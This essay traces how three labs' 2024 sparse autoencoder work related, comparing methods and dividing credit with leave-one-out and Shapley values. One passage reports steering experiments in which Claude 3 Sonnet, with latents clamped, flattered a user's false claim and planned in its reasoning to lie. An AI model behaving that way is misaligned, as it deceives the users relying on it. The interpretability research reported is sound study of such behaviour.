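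OpenAI's clearest claim of independence from Anthropic concerns initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Gao and colleagues call the same idea in Anthropic's April notes "concurrent work". This is plausible, partly because the idea was a short step from the shared encoder and decoder weights that Cunningham's group had used in 2023, though that means the two labs had a common source even here.

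### Conversations and shared history

OpenAI's researchers also talked to their counterparts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In their acknowledgements, Gao and colleagues thank 19 people for discussions. Five of them co-wrote the Sonnet paper: Adly Templeton, Trenton Bricken, Hoagy Cunningham, Tristan Hume and Chris Olah. Two more, Neel Nanda and Vikrant Varma, were on Google DeepMind's team. Bricken also commented on a draft, so at least one person at Anthropic saw OpenAI's paper before its release.

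The acknowledgements are good evidence that the labs were in contact, but they don't show when these conversations took place, what anyone disclosed in them, or whether they changed an experiment. Templeton and colleagues thank only people and teams at Anthropic, but they must have spoken to people elsewhere, since many of them are named in OpenAI's acknowledgements.

The field was so small that contact of this kind was hard to avoid. Anthropic estimated in its April notes that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and 17 of those were on its own team.

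Some of these people had also worked together before. Olah and Goh co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on the internal structure of image classifiers, when both were at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also both fitted power laws to autoencoders, applying a method that their own members had developed together. Both labs cite *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which fitted power laws to the training of language models. Its authors include Tom Henighan, who later led Anthropic's work on dictionary learning, and Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who later worked on OpenAI's autoencoders.

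Staff moves spread ideas more directly. Cunningham, the lead author of the 2023 academic paper, had joined Anthropic by April 2024. That paper mainly studied the residual stream, whereas *Towards Monosemanticity* studied an MLP layer. At Anthropic, Cunningham tested whether the residual stream would also work for models of Sonnet's design, and the team then used it for all three of Sonnet's dictionaries. The March notes cite Cunningham's paper for the same choice. In this respect, the Sonnet paper continued both 2023 projects.

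### Google DeepMind and the other two labs

Google DeepMind wrote that Anthropic's "excellent monthly updates" had inspired its own April update, and listed scaling autoencoders to larger models as one of its team's two main goals. The team had already tried several of Anthropic's suggestions. It found that ghost grads did worse than the older method of resetting dead latents, unless the extra loss was multiplied by the proportion of dead latents. Of the changes Anthropic had recommended in February, the team adopted only one, which was to set β₁ to zero in Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. β₁ controls how far each adjustment continues in the direction of earlier ones.

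Google DeepMind got the idea of setting β₁ to zero from Anthropic. Anthropic soon added a comment to its February notes saying that its view of β₁ had changed, and its April recipe uses the usual value of 0.9, as did OpenAI. Lieberum and colleagues still set β₁ to zero when they trained Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's tests had found that this sometimes helped and never hurt, so the team had its own reason to keep it.

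Anthropic also followed up on a puzzle from Nanda's work. When he repeated the one-layer experiments, he found that the latents that almost never fired all had nearly the same encoder direction. Anthropic suggested in its February notes that these latents put almost all their weight on a few neurons that are weakly active on every input, which has the same effect as a large negative offset and keeps the latents off. Nanda had already co-authored the 2022 paper *Softmax Linear Units* with Anthropic's researchers.

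The April update also has an early example of steering with latents. In the longer version, Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Arthur Conmy and Nanda used autoencoders on GPT-2 XL and found a single anger latent that steered the model better than an existing method did. Steering toward weddings gave mixed results. Templeton and colleagues cite this work, as well as gated autoencoders as a partial remedy for shrinkage. But they trained Sonnet's dictionaries with the ordinary L1 penalty, so their main result does not depend on Google DeepMind's methods.

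OpenAI and Google DeepMind each found that a standard autoencoder can be trained with a weak penalty, so that it uses many latents, and the number cut afterwards. This sometimes works better than training with a stronger penalty from the start. Gao and colleagues write that Google DeepMind had described the result independently. The finding is minor, but it is one of the few that the researchers themselves call independent.

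Gated and TopK autoencoders also look like separate solutions to shrinkage. They work differently and have different origins. Google DeepMind published first, and OpenAI then trained gated autoencoders for comparison. There is no public record of when OpenAI chose TopK, so it could have done so in response to the gated design, though this is unlikely.

Work on shrinkage is the closest thing in this history to a classic multiple discovery. At least four other attempts to deal with it had appeared in 2024 by June. Anthropic tried a penalty that levels off for strongly active latents. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey retrained part of a finished autoencoder without the penalty. Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann took the square root of the penalty's terms. Glen Taggart's ProLU removed the latents that fell below a threshold, as Google DeepMind's JumpReLU did a few months later.

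Six groups worked on the same problem within half a year, as Merton's theory would predict. The variety of their solutions is better evidence of independence than the timing, because the problem was already public. In its February notes, Anthropic described its own failed attempt, which had produced too many latents that were active on over 10% of inputs. It praised Wright and Sharkey's approach and wrote that solving shrinkage was likely to be important. When a leading lab says that a problem matters, several groups will naturally work on it at once.

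Gemma Scope was follow-up work. Lieberum and colleagues credit both Anthropic and OpenAI for its encoder initialization. They say they released it partly because results from proprietary models are difficult to build on.

### What the dates reveal about unpublished work

Outsiders can learn a little about the labs' internal work from model release dates, because a lab cannot train an autoencoder on a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic released Sonnet 78 days before it published the paper, so its team had at least that long to do the work. The team may have had much longer, because a company has a model's weights before release.

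A model's release date can be a misleading guide to when researchers trained autoencoders on it. Google released Gemma 2 2B on 31 July 2024, the same day that it announced Gemma Scope's autoencoders for every layer of that model, so the team must have had the model well before then. The release date of GPT-4 is even less useful, because OpenAI released the model in March 2023, almost 15 months before the autoencoder paper, and could have done the work at any time in that period.

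In its April notes, Anthropic wrote that it had reached several million latents "without issues". Yet over a third of the latents in the middle-sized dictionary it trained on Sonnet were dead. Either Anthropic trained that dictionary after writing the notes, or it had already trained it and left it out of them.

The notes also show that the team sometimes held results back. In March, Anthropic wrote that newer changes to its training had made some of its earlier advice unnecessary, but that it would publish them only after further testing. It published them a month later, which is a short delay for a training recipe. The delay could have been longer for work on a commercial model, where competition was also a concern.

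OpenAI probably ran some of its experiments in the last six weeks or so before its paper was published, because its comparisons include the gated autoencoder, which became public in late April. Gao and colleagues were evidently still revising the text after Anthropic's paper came out, since they quote the number of live latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary and last consulted one of their online references on 24 May. This evidence doesn't show when OpenAI did the large run on GPT-4.

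The participants' accounts help only slightly. Templeton and colleagues write that scaling had been a major priority for their team since October 2023. OpenAI's researchers have described the order of their experiments but not the dates. The labs' papers do not show when each company decided to work on its largest models, how many large runs it abandoned, or why it published when it did. Merton's theory also predicts that some groups will drop their work when a rival publishes first. If a fourth company had cancelled an autoencoder project in May 2024, there would probably be no public sign of it.

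### Why the results came so close together

The shared starting point explains most of the timing. Anthropic published the Sonnet results 230 days after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and OpenAI published its results 16 days later. The method had changed little in between. One researcher wrote in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* that the Sonnet autoencoder seemed almost identical to what Anthropic and the researcher's own team had been using eight months earlier. The remaining work was largely engineering, on problems that Bricken and colleagues had described publicly, so companies with similar skills and plenty of computing power could be expected to need similar amounts of time.

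Competition may have affected when the labs published, even if it had little effect on when they did the work. Anthropic and OpenAI sold rival products, so once one had published, the other would have had a reason to hurry if it was nearly ready. The 16-day gap is consistent with this, but also with two projects finishing at about the same time by chance, and nothing in the papers shows which explanation is right.

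Conference deadlines could also bring papers out together. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had its deadline on 22 May 2024. Two references in OpenAI's paper have an access date of 21 May, which would fit a last-minute submission, but another has an access date of 24 May, after the deadline, which fits less well. The paper later appeared at ICLR, which had its deadline in the autumn. This explanation is weaker still for Anthropic, which published on its own website and did not need to meet a deadline.

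The departures from OpenAI are harder to assess. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, left in mid-May, and Gao and colleagues thank their colleague David Farhi for supporting the work afterwards. Losing its leaders might have pushed the team to publish what it had, or slowed it down. The team lacked the compute to finish training its largest autoencoder, which suggests that it published sooner than it would have liked. But Leike wrote publicly when he left that the team had already been struggling for compute, so the departures may not have been the cause. They also can't explain why Anthropic published in May.

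The large autoencoders of 2024 are therefore better described as parallel follow-up work than as independent discoveries. OpenAI did not copy the Sonnet paper, and its work on GPT-4 would very likely have appeared without it. But all three labs came to the idea of scaling up sparse autoencoders through the work of 2023, so the timing of their results is poor evidence that the idea was bound to emerge around then.

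The results on small models make a stronger case for independent discovery. Yun's group applied dictionary learning to BERT in 2021, before Anthropic published its theory of superposition. In September and October 2023, three groups reported interpretable directions in language models: Cunningham's, Anthropic's, and one led by Alex Tamkin, whose *Codebook Features* used directions that are either on or off. These groups were not fully separate either, since Anthropic knew of the work that Sharkey supervised. But they used different methods and models, and two of the three did not have a large company's resources. Cunningham and Tamkin both later co-wrote Anthropic's May 2024 paper on Sonnet.

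## What each release added, and how credit can be divided

The three labs built on the same published work, so much of what each one achieved would probably have appeared even if that lab had not done it. This is truer of some results than others, because the releases only partly overlapped.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2024 | 21 May | 6 June | 31 July |
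| Subject models | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4, with many tests on GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B |
| Layers | One, in the middle | One, near the end | All of 2B and 9B; three of 27B |
| Latents per dictionary | 1, 4 and 34 million | Up to 16 million | 16,384 to about 1 million |
| Live latents in the largest | About 12 million | About 15 million | No overall count |
| Training method | ReLU with an L1 penalty | TopK with the AuxK loss | JumpReLU with an L0 penalty |
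| Evaluation | Ratings of latents by Claude 3 Opus; coverage of known concepts | Downstream loss; 61 labelled tasks; simple explanations; effects of removing latents | Downstream loss and reconstruction error, by site, position and type of text |
| Steering evidence | Many examples on Sonnet | A few on GPT-2 small | Earlier tests on GPT-2 XL |
| Made public | Paper and a browser of latents | Code, autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a viewer for GPT-4 latents | Weights of over 2,000 autoencoders, with tutorials and a demonstration |

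OpenAI's largest dictionary was half the size of Anthropic's but had more live latents. This comparison needs qualifying because OpenAI's training directly targeted the measure it reported. The AuxK loss acts on latents that have not activated for 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues used the same threshold to count dead latents. A latent that activates once in 9 million tokens therefore counts as live.

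### Why the reconstruction figures are not comparable

Anthropic's reconstructions had a normalised error of at most 35%, while OpenAI's fitted law gives about 23% for a dictionary of 16.8 million latents with 128 active. The two labs measured error on different scales, so the lower figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's autoencoder was more accurate.

Anthropic multiplied all its activations by one constant, so tokens with longer activation vectors count for more in the total reconstruction error. Google DeepMind did the same, with one constant for each site. OpenAI scaled every vector to length one, so every token counts equally.

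Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs two tokens, and the average activation is zero. The first token's vector has length 10 and a squared error of 1. The second has length 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Dividing the total error by a single constant, the total squared length, gives a normalised error of 1.5 / 101, or about 1.5%. Scaling each vector to length one first gives errors of 0.01 and 0.5, which average 25.5%. The second figure is about 17 times the first, although the reconstructions are the same. If the longer vector were the badly reconstructed one, the first figure would be larger.

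The test passages differed too, and OpenAI's short ones were easier to reconstruct than Google DeepMind's. The subject models also matter, since larger ones have a higher error for the same number of latents.

Downstream loss doesn't provide a common scale either. Anthropic published no figure, OpenAI expressed the increase in loss as an equivalent reduction in pretraining compute, and Google DeepMind reported the increase per token. Different models split text into different tokens, so per-token losses are not exactly comparable between them.

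Comparisons within one lab are more reliable, because researchers can train every design on the same activations. TopK did best overall in OpenAI's tests, while JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK in Google DeepMind's, so each lab's own method did best in its own tests. But Google DeepMind made a fair attempt at TopK, and used a faster, approximate version only after finding that it gave similar results.

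### What the labs had in common

Anthropic and OpenAI both showed that sparse autoencoders were feasible on a large production model. Google DeepMind's claim to have shown this is weaker, because the dictionaries it trained on the largest model it studied had only 131,072 latents each.

Anthropic and OpenAI both fitted scaling laws. Anthropic's law describes the training loss, which combines reconstruction error and the L1 penalty in a fixed proportion, while OpenAI's laws describe reconstruction error alone. Only OpenAI fitted a joint law for the total number of latents and the number active, and only OpenAI tested subject models of different sizes. Only Anthropic measured how common a concept must be before it gets its own latent.

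OpenAI and Google DeepMind each found a way to fix shrinkage, which still affected Anthropic's Sonnet dictionaries. Anthropic had tried a fix that improved the usual measures but made the latents less interpretable, for reasons that Templeton and colleagues did not know. A lower error at a given L0 is therefore not enough to show that a fix is worth using. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also checked interpretability, and their methods passed those checks.

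### What only one lab supplied

Anthropic's distinctive contribution was its survey of what the latents in a large model represent. Some were concrete, such as latents for Rosalind Franklin, Rwanda or a particular position in a list. Others were abstract, such as latents for sadness and for wanting to be alone. These two did most to favour "sad" over "happy" when Sonnet was given a text saying that John wanted to be alone and had to predict how he felt.

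The team also mapped which latents had similar directions. It found groups of latents for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and vaccines around a latent for immunology, and a group for legal immunity further away. Latents for trade-offs, conflicting principles and guilt were near the latent for inner conflict.

Many of Anthropic's safety experiments had no counterpart at the other labs. When the team clamped a latent for flattering praise to 5 times its maximum, Sonnet congratulated a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". When they clamped a latent for secrecy to the same level, Sonnet planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. They also clamped a latent for dialogue and assistants to −2 times its maximum, and Sonnet then called itself a person when asked who it was.

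Asking Sonnet about itself activated latents for ghosts, machines that become self-aware, and people who say they are fine when they aren't. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into this, since a model could use a latent about emotions just to state that it has none.

OpenAI's distinctive contribution was its set of evaluations, several of which it adapted from earlier work. Other researchers had already measured downstream loss, trained simple classifiers on single neurons and developed Neuron to Graph. OpenAI added the comparison with pretraining compute and the measure of how many outputs a latent affects, and ran the whole set on autoencoders of many sizes. Without OpenAI, someone else could have assembled a similar set from existing methods, but it is hard to estimate when.

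Only Google DeepMind released dictionaries for every layer of a modern model. OpenAI had released them for every layer of GPT-2 small, which was five years old. Lieberum and colleagues also found that running the autoencoders and the subject model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. Using 16-bit numbers halves the memory they need, which makes it easier to use many dictionaries at once.

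In 2024, He and colleagues released Llama Scope, a substitute for Gemma Scope that covers every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of how stable sets of latents are, also uses Llama Scope. If Llama Scope would have gone ahead without Gemma Scope, open dictionaries of this kind would have arrived at most five months later.

### The leave-one-out contribution

That estimate is an example of a leave-one-out contribution, which is what would have been missing, or later, if one group's work had not existed and the others' had. If v(S) is the value of what a set S of labs would have produced, and N is the set of all three, then lab i's leave-one-out contribution is

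v(N) − v(N without i)

A natural way to divide credit for showing feasibility on a large production model is to ask how much later the first public demonstration would have come without each lab. Anthropic published on 21 May and OpenAI on 6 June, so without Anthropic it would have come 16 days later. Without OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the date would not have changed. Without both Anthropic and OpenAI, the first demonstration would have been Gemma Scope, 71 days after the Sonnet paper, if its dictionaries for the 27B model count.

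The 16-day figure assumes that OpenAI would have published the same result on the same date. It is a reasonable estimate if we suppose that only the Sonnet paper was never published, since OpenAI's project was well under way when that paper came out. It is too low if OpenAI hurried because Anthropic had published.

The delay would have been longer if more of Anthropic's work had been missing. Without the April notes, OpenAI would have had to find its own way of dividing compute between latents and training steps. Without *Towards Monosemanticity*, it would have lacked its baseline design and perhaps some of its motivation to begin, although it could still have started from the paper by Cunningham's group. Starting from there might have taken months longer, but there is no good way to measure the difference.

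Without Anthropic's release, the public would have waited at least 16 more days for a first demonstration, and that demonstration would have shown less. OpenAI did not steer GPT-4, and it reported that many of GPT-4's latents did not yet fit a single meaning. Evidence that latents affect what a large model does would have taken longer still, though how much longer is unknown.

When labs can replace one another, their leave-one-out contributions can add up to less than the value they produced together. Suppose knowing that the method is feasible has a value of 1, and any one of the three labs would have been enough to establish it. Removing Anthropic leaves a value of 1, because the other two remain, so its leave-one-out contribution is 0. The same is true of OpenAI and of Google DeepMind, so the three contributions add up to 0 instead of 1.

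When two contributions are both essential, their leave-one-out contributions add up to more than the result's full value. If a result needs one lab's training method and another lab's model, removing either lab destroys all of its value. If that value is 1, each lab's leave-one-out contribution is 1, and the total is 2. A leave-one-out contribution is a good measure of what one lab changed, but it is not a share of the credit.

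### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among its contributors. Under his method, the labs would arrive one at a time, and each would receive credit for whatever it added on arrival. A lab's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

Three labs can arrive in six orders. If any one of them is enough, the first to arrive adds 1 and the other two add nothing. Each lab comes first in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/6, or a third, and the shares now add up to 1.

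The calculation can also account for dates. Suppose that without the three labs, somebody else would have shown feasibility a year after 21 May. Anthropic alone would then have brought the result forward by 365 days, OpenAI alone by 349 and Google DeepMind alone by 294.

All three labs could have supplied the 294 days, so each gets a third, or 98. Anthropic and OpenAI split the next 55 days, and Anthropic gets the last 16.

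| Lab | Days of credit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 98 + 27.5 + 16 = 141.5 | 39% |
| OpenAI | 98 + 27.5 = 125.5 | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 98 | 27% |

If the labs worked independently, publishing first therefore increased Anthropic's share of the credit only slightly. The choice of a year is arbitrary, and a shorter period would increase Anthropic's lead.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole. Labs that add the same amount to every group must get the same share, and a lab that adds nothing to any group must get nothing. When there are several separate results, a lab's total must be the sum of its shares in each.

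The requirement that shares add up to the whole is the most troublesome here, because someone has to decide which companies to count. If a fourth company had also been able to do the work, each lab's share would be a quarter instead of a third, even though the three labs had done nothing differently.

Earlier researchers are a larger omission. If *Towards Monosemanticity* counts as a separate contributor, and the result needs both this paper and at least one of the three labs, the paper gets 75% of the credit and each lab's 2024 work gets about 8%. The paper's share is 75% because it completes the result whenever at least one lab comes before it, which happens in three-quarters of the possible orders.

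If the paper by Cunningham's group would have been an equally good starting point, the two 2023 papers get 30% each and the labs about 13% each. None of these divisions is the true one, but all of them give the 2023 work more credit than any one lab's work in 2024.

Giving labs equal credit when they add the same amount is reasonable if feasibility is a yes-or-no question, but less reasonable if the quality of the evidence matters, because Anthropic's steering experiments made its demonstration more convincing than OpenAI's.

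Adding up shares of credit across separate results works for scaling laws and shrinkage, which had little to do with each other. It works less well for OpenAI's evaluations and Google DeepMind's weights, because a test of dictionary quality is more useful to people who have dictionaries to test. One would have to treat those two as a single joint result.

### When one result depends on another

The equal split also assumes that each lab could have succeeded alone. Suppose OpenAI could not have done its work without Anthropic, but Google DeepMind could. OpenAI then adds nothing to any group, so it gets no credit, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind get half each. Google DeepMind's share rises from a third to a half because it has one fewer substitute, even though its own work is the same. If both of the other labs needed Anthropic, Anthropic would get all the credit, and its leave-one-out contribution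 would also be 1.

Dependence is usually a matter of degree. This calculation leaves out Google DeepMind, which did not study a model at this scale. Let p be the probability that OpenAI would have succeeded without Anthropic. If Anthropic is counted first, it adds 1. If it is counted second, it adds 1 − p, the chance that OpenAI would have failed without it. Anthropic's Shapley value is the average of the two, 1 − p/2, and OpenAI's is p/2.

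| Chance that OpenAI would have succeeded alone | Anthropic's leave-one-out contribution | Anthropic's Shapley value | OpenAI's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The evidence about how the labs influenced each other suggests that p is high if one removes only the Sonnet paper, but lower if one removes everything Anthropic published from 2023 onwards. Two people who agree on all the facts could therefore divide the credit differently if only one of them is considering the whole research programme.

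### The value of a second result

OpenAI's leave-one-out contribution to feasibility is greater than zero, because a second demonstration makes it less likely that the first success depended on something peculiar to Sonnet or to Anthropic's methods.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much less each later success added. If every possible success rate for the method on large models seems equally likely before any results, the chance that it works on the next model is 1/2. That chance rises to 2/3 after one success, 3/4 after two and 4/5 after three, which are gains of about 17, 8 and 5 percentage points. The real gains were probably smaller, because the labs shared much of their method and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures.

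OpenAI used its own model, a later layer and a different training method from Anthropic's. Its result is therefore better evidence than a repeat of Anthropic's work would be that sparse autoencoders can work on large models, since the success did not depend on the L1 penalty or on Sonnet. But it is weaker evidence for Anthropic's particular findings. OpenAI's paper cannot confirm that the inner-conflict latent does what Anthropic's researchers thought, or that Sonnet uses its latents in the way the steering experiments suggest. Repeating those experiments would require access to Sonnet.

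### How scientists share credit in practice

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what happens to structural biologists who finish second. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Journals require them to deposit their results in a public database before publication, and the database hides each result, usually for two to six months, before releasing it. Hill and Stein could therefore identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two teams had each completed the same structure before either could see the other's work.

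The second team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the first. If the first gets 100 citations, the second gets 79, which is 44% of the total. The second paper was also nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals, but only 2.6% less likely to be published at all. In a survey, 822 structural biologists greatly overestimated the citation penalty, guessing 59% on average.

A 56 to 44 split is much closer to equal Shapley shares than to giving the winner everything. The comparison with independent labs is fair because Hill and Stein had good reason to treat the two teams as independent, and it was hard to predict which team would finish first.

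Reputation also affected the split. A well-known team that beat a little-known one received 65% of the citations, but a little-known team that beat a well-known one received only 46%, less than the team it had beaten. This would matter little between Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both prominent. It may matter more between Anthropic and Cunningham's group, which published first in 2023 and came mostly from small non-profit organisations.

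The findings may not carry over to AI research. A protein has one correct structure, so two papers about it are close substitutes, whereas the autoencoder papers differed in most of their content. Most of the penalty also depended on which journal published the paper. Among papers in the same journal, the second team's received only 4% fewer citations. Anthropic published the Sonnet paper on its own website, with no editor to judge its novelty, so the part of the penalty that depends on the journal may hardly apply.

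Teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when they lost a race took 1.4 years longer to deposit one than teams that lost later. They used the extra time to add more structures and to write more about what the protein does. A lab that learns early that it has lost can therefore change its project to add something new. OpenAI had no time to do this after the Sonnet paper, so its different emphasis was probably its own choice from the start.

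### Which training methods lasted

Citations measure the attention a contribution received, and continued use by other researchers is another sign of its value. Researchers now use Anthropic's standard design, which has an L1 penalty, mainly as a baseline. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) trains it on Llama 3.1 8B alongside TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares it with BatchTopK and JumpReLU on three models.

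OpenAI's TopK remains in use largely as BatchTopK, a later version that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number for each token. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a study of controlling a model's writing style, uses BatchTopK dictionaries of 131,072 latents to interpret the directions it finds. All the autoencoders in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also use BatchTopK.

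*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) follows OpenAI's recipe except for the BatchTopK rule and a change to how the encoder scores each latent. It keeps the AuxK loss with OpenAI's usual settings, as well as the unit-length decoder columns and the starting value for the vector b that OpenAI took from Anthropic.

JumpReLU is also used outside Google DeepMind. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses it to train autoencoders on medical text, with the same learning rate and narrow window around each threshold as Google DeepMind. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trains JumpReLU transcoders. These papers are too few to show which method is more common, but both methods were still in use two years later.

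TopK and JumpReLU are also closely related. Gao and colleagues pointed out that TopK without an encoder offset is equivalent to JumpReLU with a threshold that changes for each token so that exactly k latents pass it. They also tried replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training. This worked equally well up to the number of active latents used in training, but less well above it. BatchTopK makes the same replacement as a standard step, so after training it is a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all its latents.

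Either method could largely have replaced the other, and other groups were also working on shrinkage, so the absence of either method alone would probably have made little difference.

Google DeepMind's later release combines work from all three labs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept JumpReLU, with the version of its penalty that pushes L0 toward a chosen value. It added a second penalty on latents that are active too often, which had been a problem for both JumpReLU and TopK in 2024. It also kept the encoder initialization that came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

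The release also includes cross-layer transcoders, an Anthropic design in which a latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of several. In a simple implementation, the compute needed to train them grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues kept it roughly proportional to the number of layers by adapting code that Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's paper, had written to skip latents that are zero.

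## Whether the open releases changed who could do the research

Dividing credit among three companies leaves out how much each one's release let other people do.

### Four kinds of openness

A lab can publish a paper, training code, trained autoencoders, or a subject model that outsiders can run. A paper lets other people repeat the method on a different model, if they can pay for the training and work out whatever the paper omits. Code supplies most of the missing details, and trained weights make the training unnecessary. But an autoencoder takes a model's activations as input, so its weights are of little use to anyone who can't also run the subject model. Someone with both can test a latent on new text, or set it to a new value and see what the model writes.

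| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Yes | A tutorial only |
| Autoencoder weights | No | For GPT-2 small | For Gemma 2 |
| Subject model that outsiders can run | No | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 |

Anthropic and OpenAI published browsers for the latents in their large models, but only Google DeepMind released both a recent language model and autoencoders trained on its activations.

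### What outsiders already had

In 2023 two academics, Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller, wanted to work on an application of dictionaries but had none to use. They trained some for the MLP outputs of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, and shared the weights and code in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. They called the results "decent, but not amazing". In the larger of their two sets, only 12% to 23% of the latents were alive, probably because the L1 penalty was too strong. Marks later released dictionaries for the attention outputs and residual stream, so outsiders already had dictionaries for every layer and site of one very small model.

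GPT-2 small came next, in Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (February 2024). Bloom, an independent researcher, trained one dictionary of about 25,000 latents for each of the model's 12 layers. Replacing a layer's activations with its dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's loss from 3.3 to at most 3.57. An earlier dictionary, twice the size, had taken 20 hours and cost about $10 to train. The new ones took about three hours each, so the whole set would have cost under $20 at the same hourly rate.

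Bloom attributed much of the improvement to ghost grads, which Anthropic had described in its January notes, and then found a bug in the implementation. Some of the fall in dead latents had come from making the dictionaries smaller. Even so, the episode shows that a lab's informal notes could help someone outside that lab within weeks. Bloom did have ties to another lab, since the project's mentors, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, both worked on Google DeepMind's April update.

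Two shared tools made such releases easier to use. SAE Lens, a software library that Bloom maintains with David Chanin, loads existing autoencoders and trains new ones. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), the other tool, Neuronpedia, began in 2023 as a reference site for GPT-2 small's neurons, with a game in which players submitted over 10,000 explanations of them. It switched to autoencoders in early 2024, when it had one full-time developer, a year's funding, and pages for more than 600,000 latents, all from GPT-2 small. Visitors could test a latent on their own text, which the large labs' browsers did not allow.

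OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 small were one of several sets. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists Bloom's set in February, one for attention layers in March, one from the non-profit Apollo Research in May, OpenAI's in June and another by Bloom in July. OpenAI's autoencoders were larger and covered more points in each layer, but researchers could already study GPT-2 small with the earlier sets.

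### What was still out of reach

Training a single small autoencoder was cheap even for a modern model. Karvonen, recommending a library called dictionary_learning, says that training six autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents each, costs $1.20, or 20 cents per autoencoder. Training all six uses 200 million tokens and takes around six hours on a consumer graphics card.

Gemma Scope trained its dictionaries of this size on 4 billion tokens, 20 times as many. At the same price per token, each would cost about $4, and the 78 needed to cover three sites in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would cost roughly $310.

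A dictionary of 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B has eight times as many latents as Karvonen's, takes input vectors about 1.6 times as long, and was trained on 40 times as many tokens. Training it would therefore take about 500 times the compute and cost about $100. Training three for each of the model's 42 layers, or 126 in total, would cost about $12,500.

These figures assume one level of sparsity and no failed runs, and they leave out the extra cost of running the larger subject model. Karvonen's price also probably dates from after Gemma Scope, since the library already included BatchTopK. Still, the figures suggest that a determined academic group could have afforded a basic suite for the 2B model in 2024, but almost no such group could have produced Google DeepMind's full set of more than 2,000 autoencoders.

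Released weights saved newcomers the work of training dictionaries and some of the mistakes involved, as well as the cost of computing. Marks and Mueller gave the effort of training each dictionary as one reason to share theirs, and both their release and Bloom's needed corrections.

### How many people used Gemma Scope

There is no good count of how many people have used the open autoencoders. The main Hugging Face page for Gemma Scope's 2025 successor, by McDougall and colleagues, has no download figures. Google's *Inside the Gemmaverse* reports over a billion downloads of the Gemma models, but hardly any of the people who downloaded them will have opened an autoencoder. The best measure would be the share of papers on sparse autoencoders by authors outside the three labs, before and after July 2024. No such count seems to exist, and a list of papers that cite Gemma Scope would not show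 what their authors would have done without it.

The open releases appear to have been widely used, though the evidence is indirect. Lin reports that by March 2025 Neuronpedia held over 60 million latents and similar units from 11 models, roughly a hundred times as many as a year earlier. Gemma Scope's main release has more than 30 million latents, so it may account for much of the growth. Teachers also used Gemma Scope. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, would replace the 2024 autoencoders in its material with the new ones.

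In announcing Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind credit the original Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, on finding secret information stored in a model, and on training safer models. They give no numbers and don't identify who did the research.

### Research that needed every layer

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) used Gemma Scope to study why some latents steer a model better than others. The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each layer, for a total of 2,600 in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in the 9B model, and gave each latent two scores. The input score is high when a latent represents the tokens that activate it, and the output score is high when it represents the tokens it makes the model produce.

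In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both.

Finding this pattern required dictionaries at more than one layer. The pattern may also help explain why Anthropic had difficulty using the text that activated a latent to predict what the latent would do. Anthropic trained its dictionaries on activations from halfway through Sonnet, and if Sonnet resembles Gemma, a latent there does not necessarily promote the tokens it responds to.

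Zaher and colleagues relied on Gemma Scope even more heavily. To compare scaling laws between layers, they needed autoencoders of several sizes and sparsity levels at each layer.

Other researchers used the release only as a check. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained its own autoencoders on GPT-2 small, then repeated a test with two of Google DeepMind's dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The repeated test added latents from a dictionary of 32,768 latents to one of 16,384 and measured the change in reconstruction error.

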